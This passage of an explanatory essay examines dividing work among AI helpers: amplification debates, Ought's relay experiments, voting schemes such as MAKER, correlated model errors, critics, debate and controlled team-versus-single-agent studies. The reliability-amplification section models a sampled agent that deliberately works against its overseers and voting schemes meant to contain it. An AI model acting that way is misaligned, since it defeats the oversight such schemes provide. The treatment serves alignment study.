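The largest gain came on a test whose questions concern pairs of entries scattered through a long list. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.1%, and the recursive version scored 58%. An agent that summarised the text as it read also scored close to zero, perhaps because it discarded each entry's details before reaching the other entry in the pair. On research questions that required searching 1,000 documents, the recursive version scored 91% and the summarising agent 70%. These tasks are easy to divide because a short program can list all the pieces and specify what to do with each. The results are less informative about problems where most of the work is finding the right pieces.

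### Ought's experiments with people

The non-profit Ought studied how to divide tasks using human helpers, because it saw people as a useful stand-in for models that don't exist yet. In its basic design, each participant opens a workspace containing one question and has a short time, such as 15 minutes, to make progress on it. The participant can answer, ask subquestions or open a pointer, and must divide a limited budget among the subquestions. A different person handles each workspace, so nobody can build up an understanding that never gets written down.

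Such a system can in principle carry out any algorithm, because the participants can act as the parts of a computer. If it fails, it must be because people with 15 minutes each couldn't find the right procedure. Ought's staff thought causal reasoning was a promising kind of task to divide. They were less sure about a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, where a student would rely on concepts built up over weeks of easier exercises.

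In relay programming, a harsher test, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler in ten-minute turns, each taking over from the last. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had forecast that ten-minute turns would make one hard puzzle take more than 50 times as long. He estimated that it would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 participants, and would probably never succeed unless one of them was an expert who could solve it alone within a turn. The relay went badly, and Shah later pointed to his forecast as evidence that supporters of decomposition had expected this.

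The length of a turn matters a lot because each newcomer must use part of it to catch up. Suppose a puzzle needs 300 minutes of fresh work and each newcomer takes 8 minutes to understand what the others have left. Ten-minute turns leave 2 useful minutes each, so the puzzle takes 150 people. With 30-minute turns, 14 people are enough. If catching up takes 10 minutes, a relay of ten-minute turns never finishes, however many people join. Shah said he would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.

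The people in the relay were also strangers who had little chance to develop shared habits. Copies of one model could learn once how to divide work and leave notes, and then use that protocol everywhere. Shah also recalled that Ought had looked for the hardest cases. The relay's failure is good evidence that untrained people working in very short turns fail at problems that require keeping a lot in mind, but it is weaker evidence about trained helpers that can read hundreds of pages at once.

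Ought's staff later argued for a more modest use of division, in which a model receives feedback on the separate steps of its work instead of only on the final result. They expected to still need some training on final results, but thought that relying on it less would help.

### Does insight need one mind?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) doubts that any arrangement of short-lived helpers could produce certain ideas. He imagines copies of a bright agent that each start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop existing. He asks how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to build it. Someone who doesn't understand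 calculus would be very unlikely to think of such a comparison.

Yudkowsky grants that the agents could act as parts of a computer running a cleverer program. But then the understanding would belong to the program, and the agents would be following rules whose purpose they couldn't see. He compares them to a dog trained to operate a computer. The team might get the right answer, but its members couldn't judge whether the answer was right or know what it was for.

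He also questions the analogy with game search. In Go, the final score shows whether more search has led to better play. Without such a score, a system that runs for longer may settle on a mediocre move and stay there, and copying its later states into a new network would not help. Christiano accepts in reply that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

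Christiano calls the dispute a disagreement about whether thinking can be divided, and proposes to settle it by experiment. He had raised much the same difficulty himself in *Capability amplification*, which asks how people who each live for one day and have never encountered calculus could write a very good textbook on general relativity. No single person would understand the theory, so the group would have to explain it using understanding spread across many people, which he says sounds hard.

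The discussion under Yudkowsky's post narrows the disagreement to how much time each helper needs. A defender of the proposal asked whether 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in succession, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. Even if it succeeded, this relay would use about 1,900 years of labour to do one year's work. The sceptic conceded that a week was probably long enough, because each newcomer could absorb what the others had found and still have time to add to it. But he doubted that even ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist working for a week.

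Another participant doubted that a week would be enough for creative science and engineering. A helper might need the whole week to understand the current state of a hard problem, leaving no time to advance it. As in the relay, catching up takes time away from new work, but here it takes more.

The defender's answer was to divide the knowledge as well as the work. For example, a theory might be the only one that satisfies two constraints, and a different helper could be responsible for each constraint. Anything that people can write down formally can be spread across many helpers in this way, and an expert's intuition would then be a shortcut to conclusions that the formal steps reach more slowly. The team could replace sudden insights with a search through a large number of candidate ideas, if it can reliably tell good ideas from ones that only look good. This reply is most convincing for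 mature mathematics and less so for the period before anyone has found the formal version, which is when Yudkowsky's agents would have to do their inventing.

The defender expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared and was told that progress had been reasonable but much slower than hoped, and that it was on physics questions easier than Yudkowsky's example.

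In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than existing bureaucracies. He argued that most officials are decent people who want to help, so removing office politics would not fix much. He had seen plenty of coordination problems even in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal. People with good intentions still find it hard to tell, from inside one part of a project, how much trouble a change would cause another part.

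An engineer who joined the debate said that on his teams, about ten people could design something none of them could have designed alone, but they had to explain things to one another constantly. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. If a coordinator sends the laser question to one helper and the algorithm question to another, neither helper is in a position to solve the laser problem by changing the algorithm.

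Shah replied that, unlike officials, copies of a model could all use a protocol that developers had worked out once, so the protocol could be far more careful than any that a company could teach its staff. Wentworth accepted this point but said that it should then be central to the proposals, and that people should be testing such protocols now. He was less impressed by the size of the tree, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

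Another participant, drawing on a handful of mostly programming projects, offered a crude rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people produce ten times as much as one. Under that rule, 90% of the labour is wasted, but the team still does better than its best member working alone, which is all that amplification requires. The engineer's laser problem is a bigger threat to amplification, because a bad division of the task can miss a solution that one person with the whole design in mind would have found.

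## Checking each other's work: when errors cancel and when they spread

Even a well-divided task can fail if one helper makes a mistake and the others build on it. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a helper gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

One remedy is to give every step to several helpers and take the majority's answer. Let each helper be wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and assume that all wrong helpers give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. A vote among three then fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

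$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

When $e$ is 1%, the vote fails on about 0.03% of steps, and the chance of finishing all 1,000 rises to 74%. Five votes raise it to 99%.

These figures assume that the copies make errors independently. Suppose each step also has a 0.1% chance of containing something that misleads every copy in the same way, such as a date written month first that all of them read as day first. At such a step, the copies vote unanimously for the wrong answer. However many copies vote, the chance of finishing can't exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

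| Votes per step | Independent errors only | With a shared error on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 37% |

### Reliability amplification

Amplification can make errors more common. If a question goes to ten helpers and a serious failure by any one spoils the answer, a failure rate of 1% per helper becomes almost 10% for the team. A few more rounds would make failure nearly certain. In 2016 Christiano proposed pairing amplification with reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually works into a slower one that fails much less often.

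He models unreliability as a random draw. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent drawn behaves well on every input, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it works against us. His scheme draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approval.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano accepts failure in those cases. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time, and the scheme's value depends on this case. If the good agents couldn't recognise the bad proposal, it would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about 1%, the same as with a single agent. If they could reduce its chance of winning to a tenth, the overall failure rate would fall to about 0.32%.

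Ordinary computers can run a calculation three times and compare the results. Proposed actions are harder to compare because many different actions can be good. Christiano imagines a policy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of this policy can't agree on which good answer to pick, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

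Three good agents may each have a sound long plan, but once the team takes the first step of one plan, it depends on the agent that understands it. If that agent fails later, the others can't carry on. The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer bad agent could cause failures too subtle for the others to anticipate.

Voting has to cut the failure rate by more than amplification raises it. Suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and voting then turns a rate of $x$ into about $3x^2$. A full round takes $\varepsilon$ to $300\varepsilon^2$, so a rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03%, while a rate of 1% rises to 3%. The break-even point is about 0.33%. This is optimistic, since Christiano thinks failures would more likely fall by a constant factor when recognition is imperfect. Cutting them by about a factor of three each round, as from 1% to 0.32%, wouldn't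 offset a tenfold increase.

Christiano's model also leaves out failures tied to particular questions. If an agent gets a question wrong almost every time, a vote among its copies makes the wrong answer even more likely. He treats this as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Language models working alone had been reliable only up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

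The MAKER system makes a fresh set of calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call includes the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next set of calls. No call includes the earlier history, so a long record can't confuse the model.

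MAKER keeps drawing answers for a move until one has $k$ more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

When $p$ is above 50%, the error shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

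| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Short answers from GPT-4.1 mini were wrong about once in 1,000, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, sometimes because the model had made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. With these rules, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

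The run needed at least 3.1 million valid answers, three for every move, and the few moves that needed more added almost nothing to the cost. Small models suited the job because their error rates per move were comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models. GPT-4.1 mini cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models considered.

Splitting the puzzle into single moves also kept the cost of voting low. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, the same paper's cost formula implies that asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost. Asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, because a call would almost never get all of them right.

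The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Its rules define what a step is, the prompt supplies the strategy, and a short description of the position contains all the information needed for the next call. Meyerson and colleagues could also compute the right move for any position when choosing $k$. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, the company behind the project, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The result is strong evidence about executing a plan reliably, but it provides little evidence about whether short-lived helpers could come up with one, which Yudkowsky doubts.

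In a preliminary follow-up, models proposed ways of splitting multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached its 95% target with six-digit numbers. Multiplication already has a well-known way to split it up, so this was only a small step towards handling problems that don't.

### Steps that most copies get wrong

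One of MAKER's moves took 18 votes to settle. Meyerson and colleagues published sample wrong answers for that move, in which the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but if most answers had contained this misreading, the voting rule would have favoured the wrong move.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Again the prompt supplied the strategy, and each call made one move. Models hardly ever erred on most moves but erred more than half the time on a few. The success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini were:

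| Pieces per block | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A hard move could matter more than a puzzle's length. With GPT-5.2, voting succeeded in 96% of runs on the 288-move puzzle and in none on the 255-move one. Extra votes make errors more likely at a hard move. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of choosing the right move to 23%, and a lead of ten cuts it to under 2%.

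LEAD, the remedy in the last column, starts with several separate answers and accepts them if they all agree, so it misses any error they all share. If they disagree, the model plays eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD takes a vote over these longer attempts. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

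### Different models, same mistakes

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed team might avoid some of these failures. But on general knowledge questions, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions with more options each, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

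Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. A developer who builds a team from the best models of different companies may therefore get less independence than they expect.

Some agreement on wrong answers comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that agree on a different answer may all be right.

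When models share errors, a majority vote can score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this overstates the group's ability, because with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, at least one will often be right by luck.

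*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents shared errors with a simple model of nine voters judging a yes-or-no question. With probability $q$, something about the case misleads them all. Each voter then errs with probability $r$, instead of the usual $p$. If $B(x)$ is the chance that at least five of nine voters err when each errs with probability $x$, the majority is wrong with probability

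$$(1-q)\,B(p) + q\,B(r).$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%, $r$ is 80% and $q$ is 1%. The majority is then wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 0.003% if there were no misleading cases. A 5–4 verdict is wrong about 47% of the time and a unanimous one about 0.2%, so it makes sense to send close votes to a person. But about one in seven wrong verdicts is unanimous, and a developer who trains an imitator only on unanimous answers would keep those errors in the training data.

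Counting votes in stages can also produce the wrong result. If three team leaders each collect three votes and report only their group's majority, an answer with four of the nine votes can beat one with five by winning two groups 2–1 and losing the third 3–0. The leaders can avoid this by reporting the vote counts.

### Reading the work and looking for flaws

A critic reads a piece of work and looks for a flaw, which may take much less effort than producing another answer. Suppose the work is wrong with probability $e$, and the critic rejects bad work with probability $c$ and good work with probability $f$. If the helper makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, the proportion of accepted work that is wrong is

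$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

With $e$ at 10%, $c$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, only about 2.3% of accepted work is wrong. If the critic rejects good and bad work equally often, 10% of accepted work is wrong, the same as with no checking. Fresh attempts also help little on questions the helper nearly always gets wrong. When $e$ is 90%, about 65% of the work the same critic accepts is wrong.

A critic that is no more capable than the helper can add much only when finding a flaw is easier than avoiding it. Filling in a sudoku grid is hard, but spotting two 7s in the same row is easy. In the refund shop, a critic that compares a summary with the delivery record can notice that the summary includes "signed for" but omits "by a neighbour". Deciding whether the customer is lying, however, is about as hard for the critic as for the helper, and a critic built on the same model may accept the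 same false story.

In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one agent drafts part of a software design, a second checks it and a third repairs it. For designs of a system's behaviour, a formal verifier also checks for faults such as deadlock, where parts wait for one another forever, and gives the repair agent an example of the failure to work from.

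The team reliably produced more designs that followed the formal language's rules than a single agent did, but it made their meaning more accurate only with some models. This fits the condition for useful critics, since a program can check form mechanically, while checking meaning requires much of the understanding needed to write the design. The comparison covers the whole team, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

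Kim and colleagues tested a case where checking offered no such advantage. They had one model judge other models, using its own answers as the key. The judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it marked down better models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. A critic with access to the delivery record, a calculator or a formal verifier can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to rely on its own answer.

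### Discussion or a vote

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own, an arrangement often called debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The average scores were:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
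|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of discussion take 15 calls per question, three times as many as the plain vote, so a comparison with equal numbers of calls would probably favour voting even more. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% by voting and 67% after five rounds of discussion. Discussion did slightly better on some other tests, including medicine and common sense for Qwen. These models are small by current standards, but Choi and colleagues saw much the same pattern with a model of 32 billion parameters.

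They explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is a count of imaginary votes. An agent with six votes for the right answer and four for others gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it hears five answers from agents with the same belief, three will be right on average. Adding them to its count gives an average of nine right votes out of 15, which is still 60%. Discussion can move a particular group towards or away from the right answer, but the average belief doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale.

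The argument assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that can follow a good proof might abandon its own wrong answer however many others share it, and then discussion would raise the average. Discussion could also lower the average if fluent wrong arguments were more persuasive than clumsy right ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which adapts the theory of error-correcting codes to teams of models, leaves debate outside its main results because its messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving right answers more influence than wrong ones, which in practice requires some way to recognise which answers are right.

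Their agents all saw the same question, so they had no missing facts to give each other. But in the refund team, only the helper that read the delivery record knows about the neighbour. If the team votes before that helper reports it, the others may outvote that helper. Such a team needs some communication, though it may or may not do better than one model that reads everything.

The same messages can spread a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of AI agents and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the team then acted on it. In one part of the data, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a visible symptom, compared with 5 for invented facts.

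In 90% of the failed runs by one team system, Magentic-One, the agents never used evidence in the record that contradicted the mistake. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents noticed such evidence in time.

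## Do teams of language models beat a single model?

A team whose members pass on each other's mistakes may still do better than one model working alone. Testing this requires comparing the team with a single copy of the same model, with the same tools and total number of tokens, so that the two differ only in how the work is organised. If only the team has a search engine, its higher score may come from the search engine.

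Tokens are the hardest of these to keep equal. Suppose the refund shop replaces its single model with a team (the figures here are invented). A coordinator reads the 1,000-token request and writes 300 tokens of instructions. Three workers each read the request and 100 tokens of instructions, and each writes a 1,000-token report. A summariser reads the request and all three reports, then writes 500 tokens ending in a decision. At $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the team costs 4.6 cents per request and the single model costs 2.1 cents. A fair test would allow the single model another 2.5 cents per request, perhaps for a second analysis.

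Equal time is another reasonable standard, and it favours teams because workers can write simultaneously. In this example, though, the team needs 18 seconds at 100 tokens a second, only slightly less than the single model's 20, because the workers have to wait for the coordinator and the summariser has to wait for the workers.

### Where messages lose information

Many real teams have roughly this layout. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans a search, workers that search in parallel, and a separate agent for citations. Each worker has its own context window, the text a model can take in at once. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Anthropic as saying that the workers compress information, because each one reads widely and sends back only the most important tokens.

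The instructions a worker receives can leave out something important, just as its summary can. Suppose a customer complains that the wrong item arrived, but the coordinator asks the delivery worker only whether the parcel arrived. The worker correctly answers yes, but doesn't mention that the courier recorded half the expected weight, because it wasn't asked about the contents.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures of this kind in teams whose members keep private records. One is "scope distortion", whose closest match in the paper's table is disobeying the task specification. Another is "delegation without integration", whose closest match is ignoring another agent's input. A team can also fail to discover that one of its members has the ability it needs.

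Some information disappears even when a message omits nothing that its writer could have put into words. As a model works, it stores many numbers for every token it has processed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, point out that text messages discard these numbers, so the next agent has to reconstruct the reasoning from the words. They compared single models with teams that passed text and with teams that passed the stored numbers directly. The average changes in accuracy over six tests of maths, science, programming and common sense were:

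| Model | Team passing text | Team passing stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +2.5 points | +2.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.6 points | +6.2 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | −4.1 points | −1.7 points |

The direct channel did better on average with all three models, though only slightly with the smallest. The averages depend heavily on short tests. Ministral's text-passing team fell from 50% to 26.7% on a maths contest with 30 questions, a difference of seven answers.

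Yu and colleagues then trained the final agent to make better use of the stored numbers. With Qwen3-8B, the trained team scored 76.7% on the same contest, compared with 50% for the single model. But the single model had no extra training, so the gain could come from the team, the training or both.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of multi-step tasks that require tools. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same prompts and tools. One model became unavailable partway through, which left 260 combinations.

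In a coordinated team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the reports. In a discussing team, the members exchanged arguments as equals, and a hybrid team combined the two arrangements. The last kind of team consisted of isolated workers who never communicated. The average success rates included:

| Tasks | Single agent | Coordinated team | Isolated workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
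| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Teams whose agents discussed the task did slightly better than the single agent on office work (66.4%) and web research (34.7%). On average across all kinds of teams and tasks, working in a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

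The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one worker could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' results before starting, and together they covered more material than a single agent making one search after another.

A single agent crafted a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and moving the stone into the crafting grid. The coordinated team assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. The messages between team members used tokens that the team could have spent on getting the steps right.

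Kim, Gu and colleagues deliberately joined the isolated workers' outputs without a vote or any comparison between them, so nothing in the team could remove an error. The workers' poor results are therefore not evidence against the voting described in the previous section.

They also report that isolated workers amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed at the tasks themselves only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

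### What the teams cost

Kim, Gu and colleagues say that they gave the teams and the single agents equal reasoning budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but their efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with equal total token use. Coordinated teams and single agents had almost the same overall success rate, about 46%, but the single agents achieved about three times as much success per thousand tokens. That implies the coordinated teams used about three times as many tokens. The budget may have left out some of the tokens used for messages. If so, the teams' failures in Minecraft look even worse, and some of their improvement in finance may have come from using more tokens.

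Larger teams also need more turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response. The curve that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted for a team of $n$ agents is

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

For ten agents, this predicts about 157 turns, whereas a single agent averaged 7.2. If the total budget is fixed, each agent soon has little left for its own reasoning, and the paper puts the practical limit at three or four agents. But in one of its experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven.

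*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. Low token use per agent doesn't show that eight agents built a better application than one would have.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular team systems into 14 kinds, based on six experts' reading of the records. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across 1,642 runs. Some failures came from how a system was specified, such as when an agent disregarded its task or repeated a step. Others arose between agents, such as when one ignored another's input or didn't ask for clarification it needed. The rest happened because the result wasn't checked adequately.

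According to a summary by Antoine Buteau, system design accounted for 44.2% of the failures and misalignment between agents for 32.3%, which leaves about 23.5% for inadequate checking. A single model can also ignore its task or stop without checking its answer, so many of these failures may be largely unrelated to working in a team. The failure rates cover only teams, so they don't show how a single model would have done on the same tasks.

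Teams sometimes fail because of simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first has to list a set number of team members in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for 53% of the failures on a general knowledge test and 57% on a maths test. In these cases the team produced no final answer, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could have solved the problem.

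Other failures depend on how the team reaches a decision. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a few cases in which teams estimated probabilities. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

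A coordinator can prevent some of these errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that single agents left out a fact they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, while teams with a coordinator did so in about 8%. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, which are more elaborate, and 1.8% in teams with a coordinator.

### One model in every role

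If all the members of a team run on the same model, that model might be able to play every role in a single call. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested this by turning each member's role into a "skill", a short description of a job and how to do it. The model then worked through all the skills in labelled sections of one call. Li changed only the instructions, so this differs from training one model on a team's output.

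For school maths problems, the original team had one agent to split the problem, one to solve it and one to check the answer. The programming team wrote code, criticised it and revised it. For questions that combine several facts, four agents planned, extracted facts, reasoned and wrote the answer. All of them used GPT-4o mini:

| Test | Team's score | One call's score | Team's tokens | One call's tokens |
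|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions combining facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single call nearly matched or beat the team while using about half as many tokens, and it halved the waiting time on average. The perfect programming scores don't show that the code worked, because Li checked only that it was valid Python.

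These teams were easy to merge because their members worked in a fixed order and could all read the same history. Li argues that a single agent can reproduce a team's behaviour exactly only if the team's communication can be put in sequence, no member has private information and all members use the same model. Debates and independent samples don't meet all three conditions, but a single model could still score as well by reaching equally good answers in another way.

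A single agent may also struggle to choose among too many skills. Li tested collections of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose reliably up to a certain size, after which its accuracy fell sharply. Skills with similar descriptions made the problem worse. Sorting skills into groups, so that the model chose a group and then a skill within it, helped while still using only one agent.

### Developers' own accounts

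The best-known claim that teams do better comes from Anthropic (2025), which was describing its own product. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 models as workers beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

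Anthropic compares a team of models with a single model, but doesn't give them equal numbers of tokens. The company says teams work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* says they use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single research agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so this figure doesn't show how many more tokens a team uses than a single agent.

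A context window limits how much one agent can read, so a team may be a practical way to use those tokens. The result does not show how well the single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, perhaps by saving notes and restarting with a fresh context.

Anthropic's team of models also mixed two models, with the stronger one in the lead role. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that coordinated teams doing web research scored higher with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with the roles reversed. With Anthropic's models, strong workers and a weak coordinator scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. With the other two companies' models, mixing models in a coordinated team lowered the score.

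ByteByteGo adds that teams are less effective when the parts of a job depend closely on one another, as in much programming. Porting existing software may be easier to divide, because the old program already defines what each part should do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner used about 50 parallel workflows to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, also from 2026, are another developer's example of dividing up a large project. Finishing such a project shows that a team can do the work, but someone would have to give a single agent the same job and number of tokens to find out whether the work needed a team.

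### When the single model improves

The case for using a team is strongest for jobs like financial analysis, where workers can handle parts separately and a coordinator can combine and check their reports. Teams are also promising for large searches when the material won't fit into one context window. For short jobs in which each step depends on the last, a single model did better in controlled tests.

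The better a single model is, the less a team can improve on it. A team can raise a success rate of 35% by up to 65 percentage points, but a rate of 90% by at most 10. Kim, Gu and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Gao and colleagues, which found that teams help less as models improve and that the best single models often beat teams.

Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest a threshold, with teams bringing little benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Software repairs fit this rule. Command-line tasks fit less well, because coordination made results worse even though the single agent solved only 34.4% of them. OpenAI's models go against the rule in finance, where they solved 46.5% of the tasks alone and 79% in coordinated teams. (That last figure comes from a breakdown by company that doesn't average out to the paper's overall result, so it may be too high.)

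The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls the threshold its most robust finding, but the evidence comes from only six sets of tasks. When Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results within each set, they still found clearly that tasks on which single agents did well tended to have higher success rates overall. But the threshold depends on a more specific effect, that the benefit of adding agents falls as the single agent's score rises, and they report this only as a directional pattern.

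Better models also make better team members. They are less likely to break a required format, which would remove many of the failures in AgentVerse. But their work may also need less correction. In the team that Wei and colleagues built to design software systems, the repair agent runs only after a draft fails an automatic check, so it would have nothing to do if a model's drafts always passed.

The strongest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models can probably do some of the tasks alone that those models needed a team for. A team may still finish sooner, because its workers can look up hundreds of company boards at the same time, while even a much better single agent has to finish one search before starting the next.

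## How the fast imitator is trained

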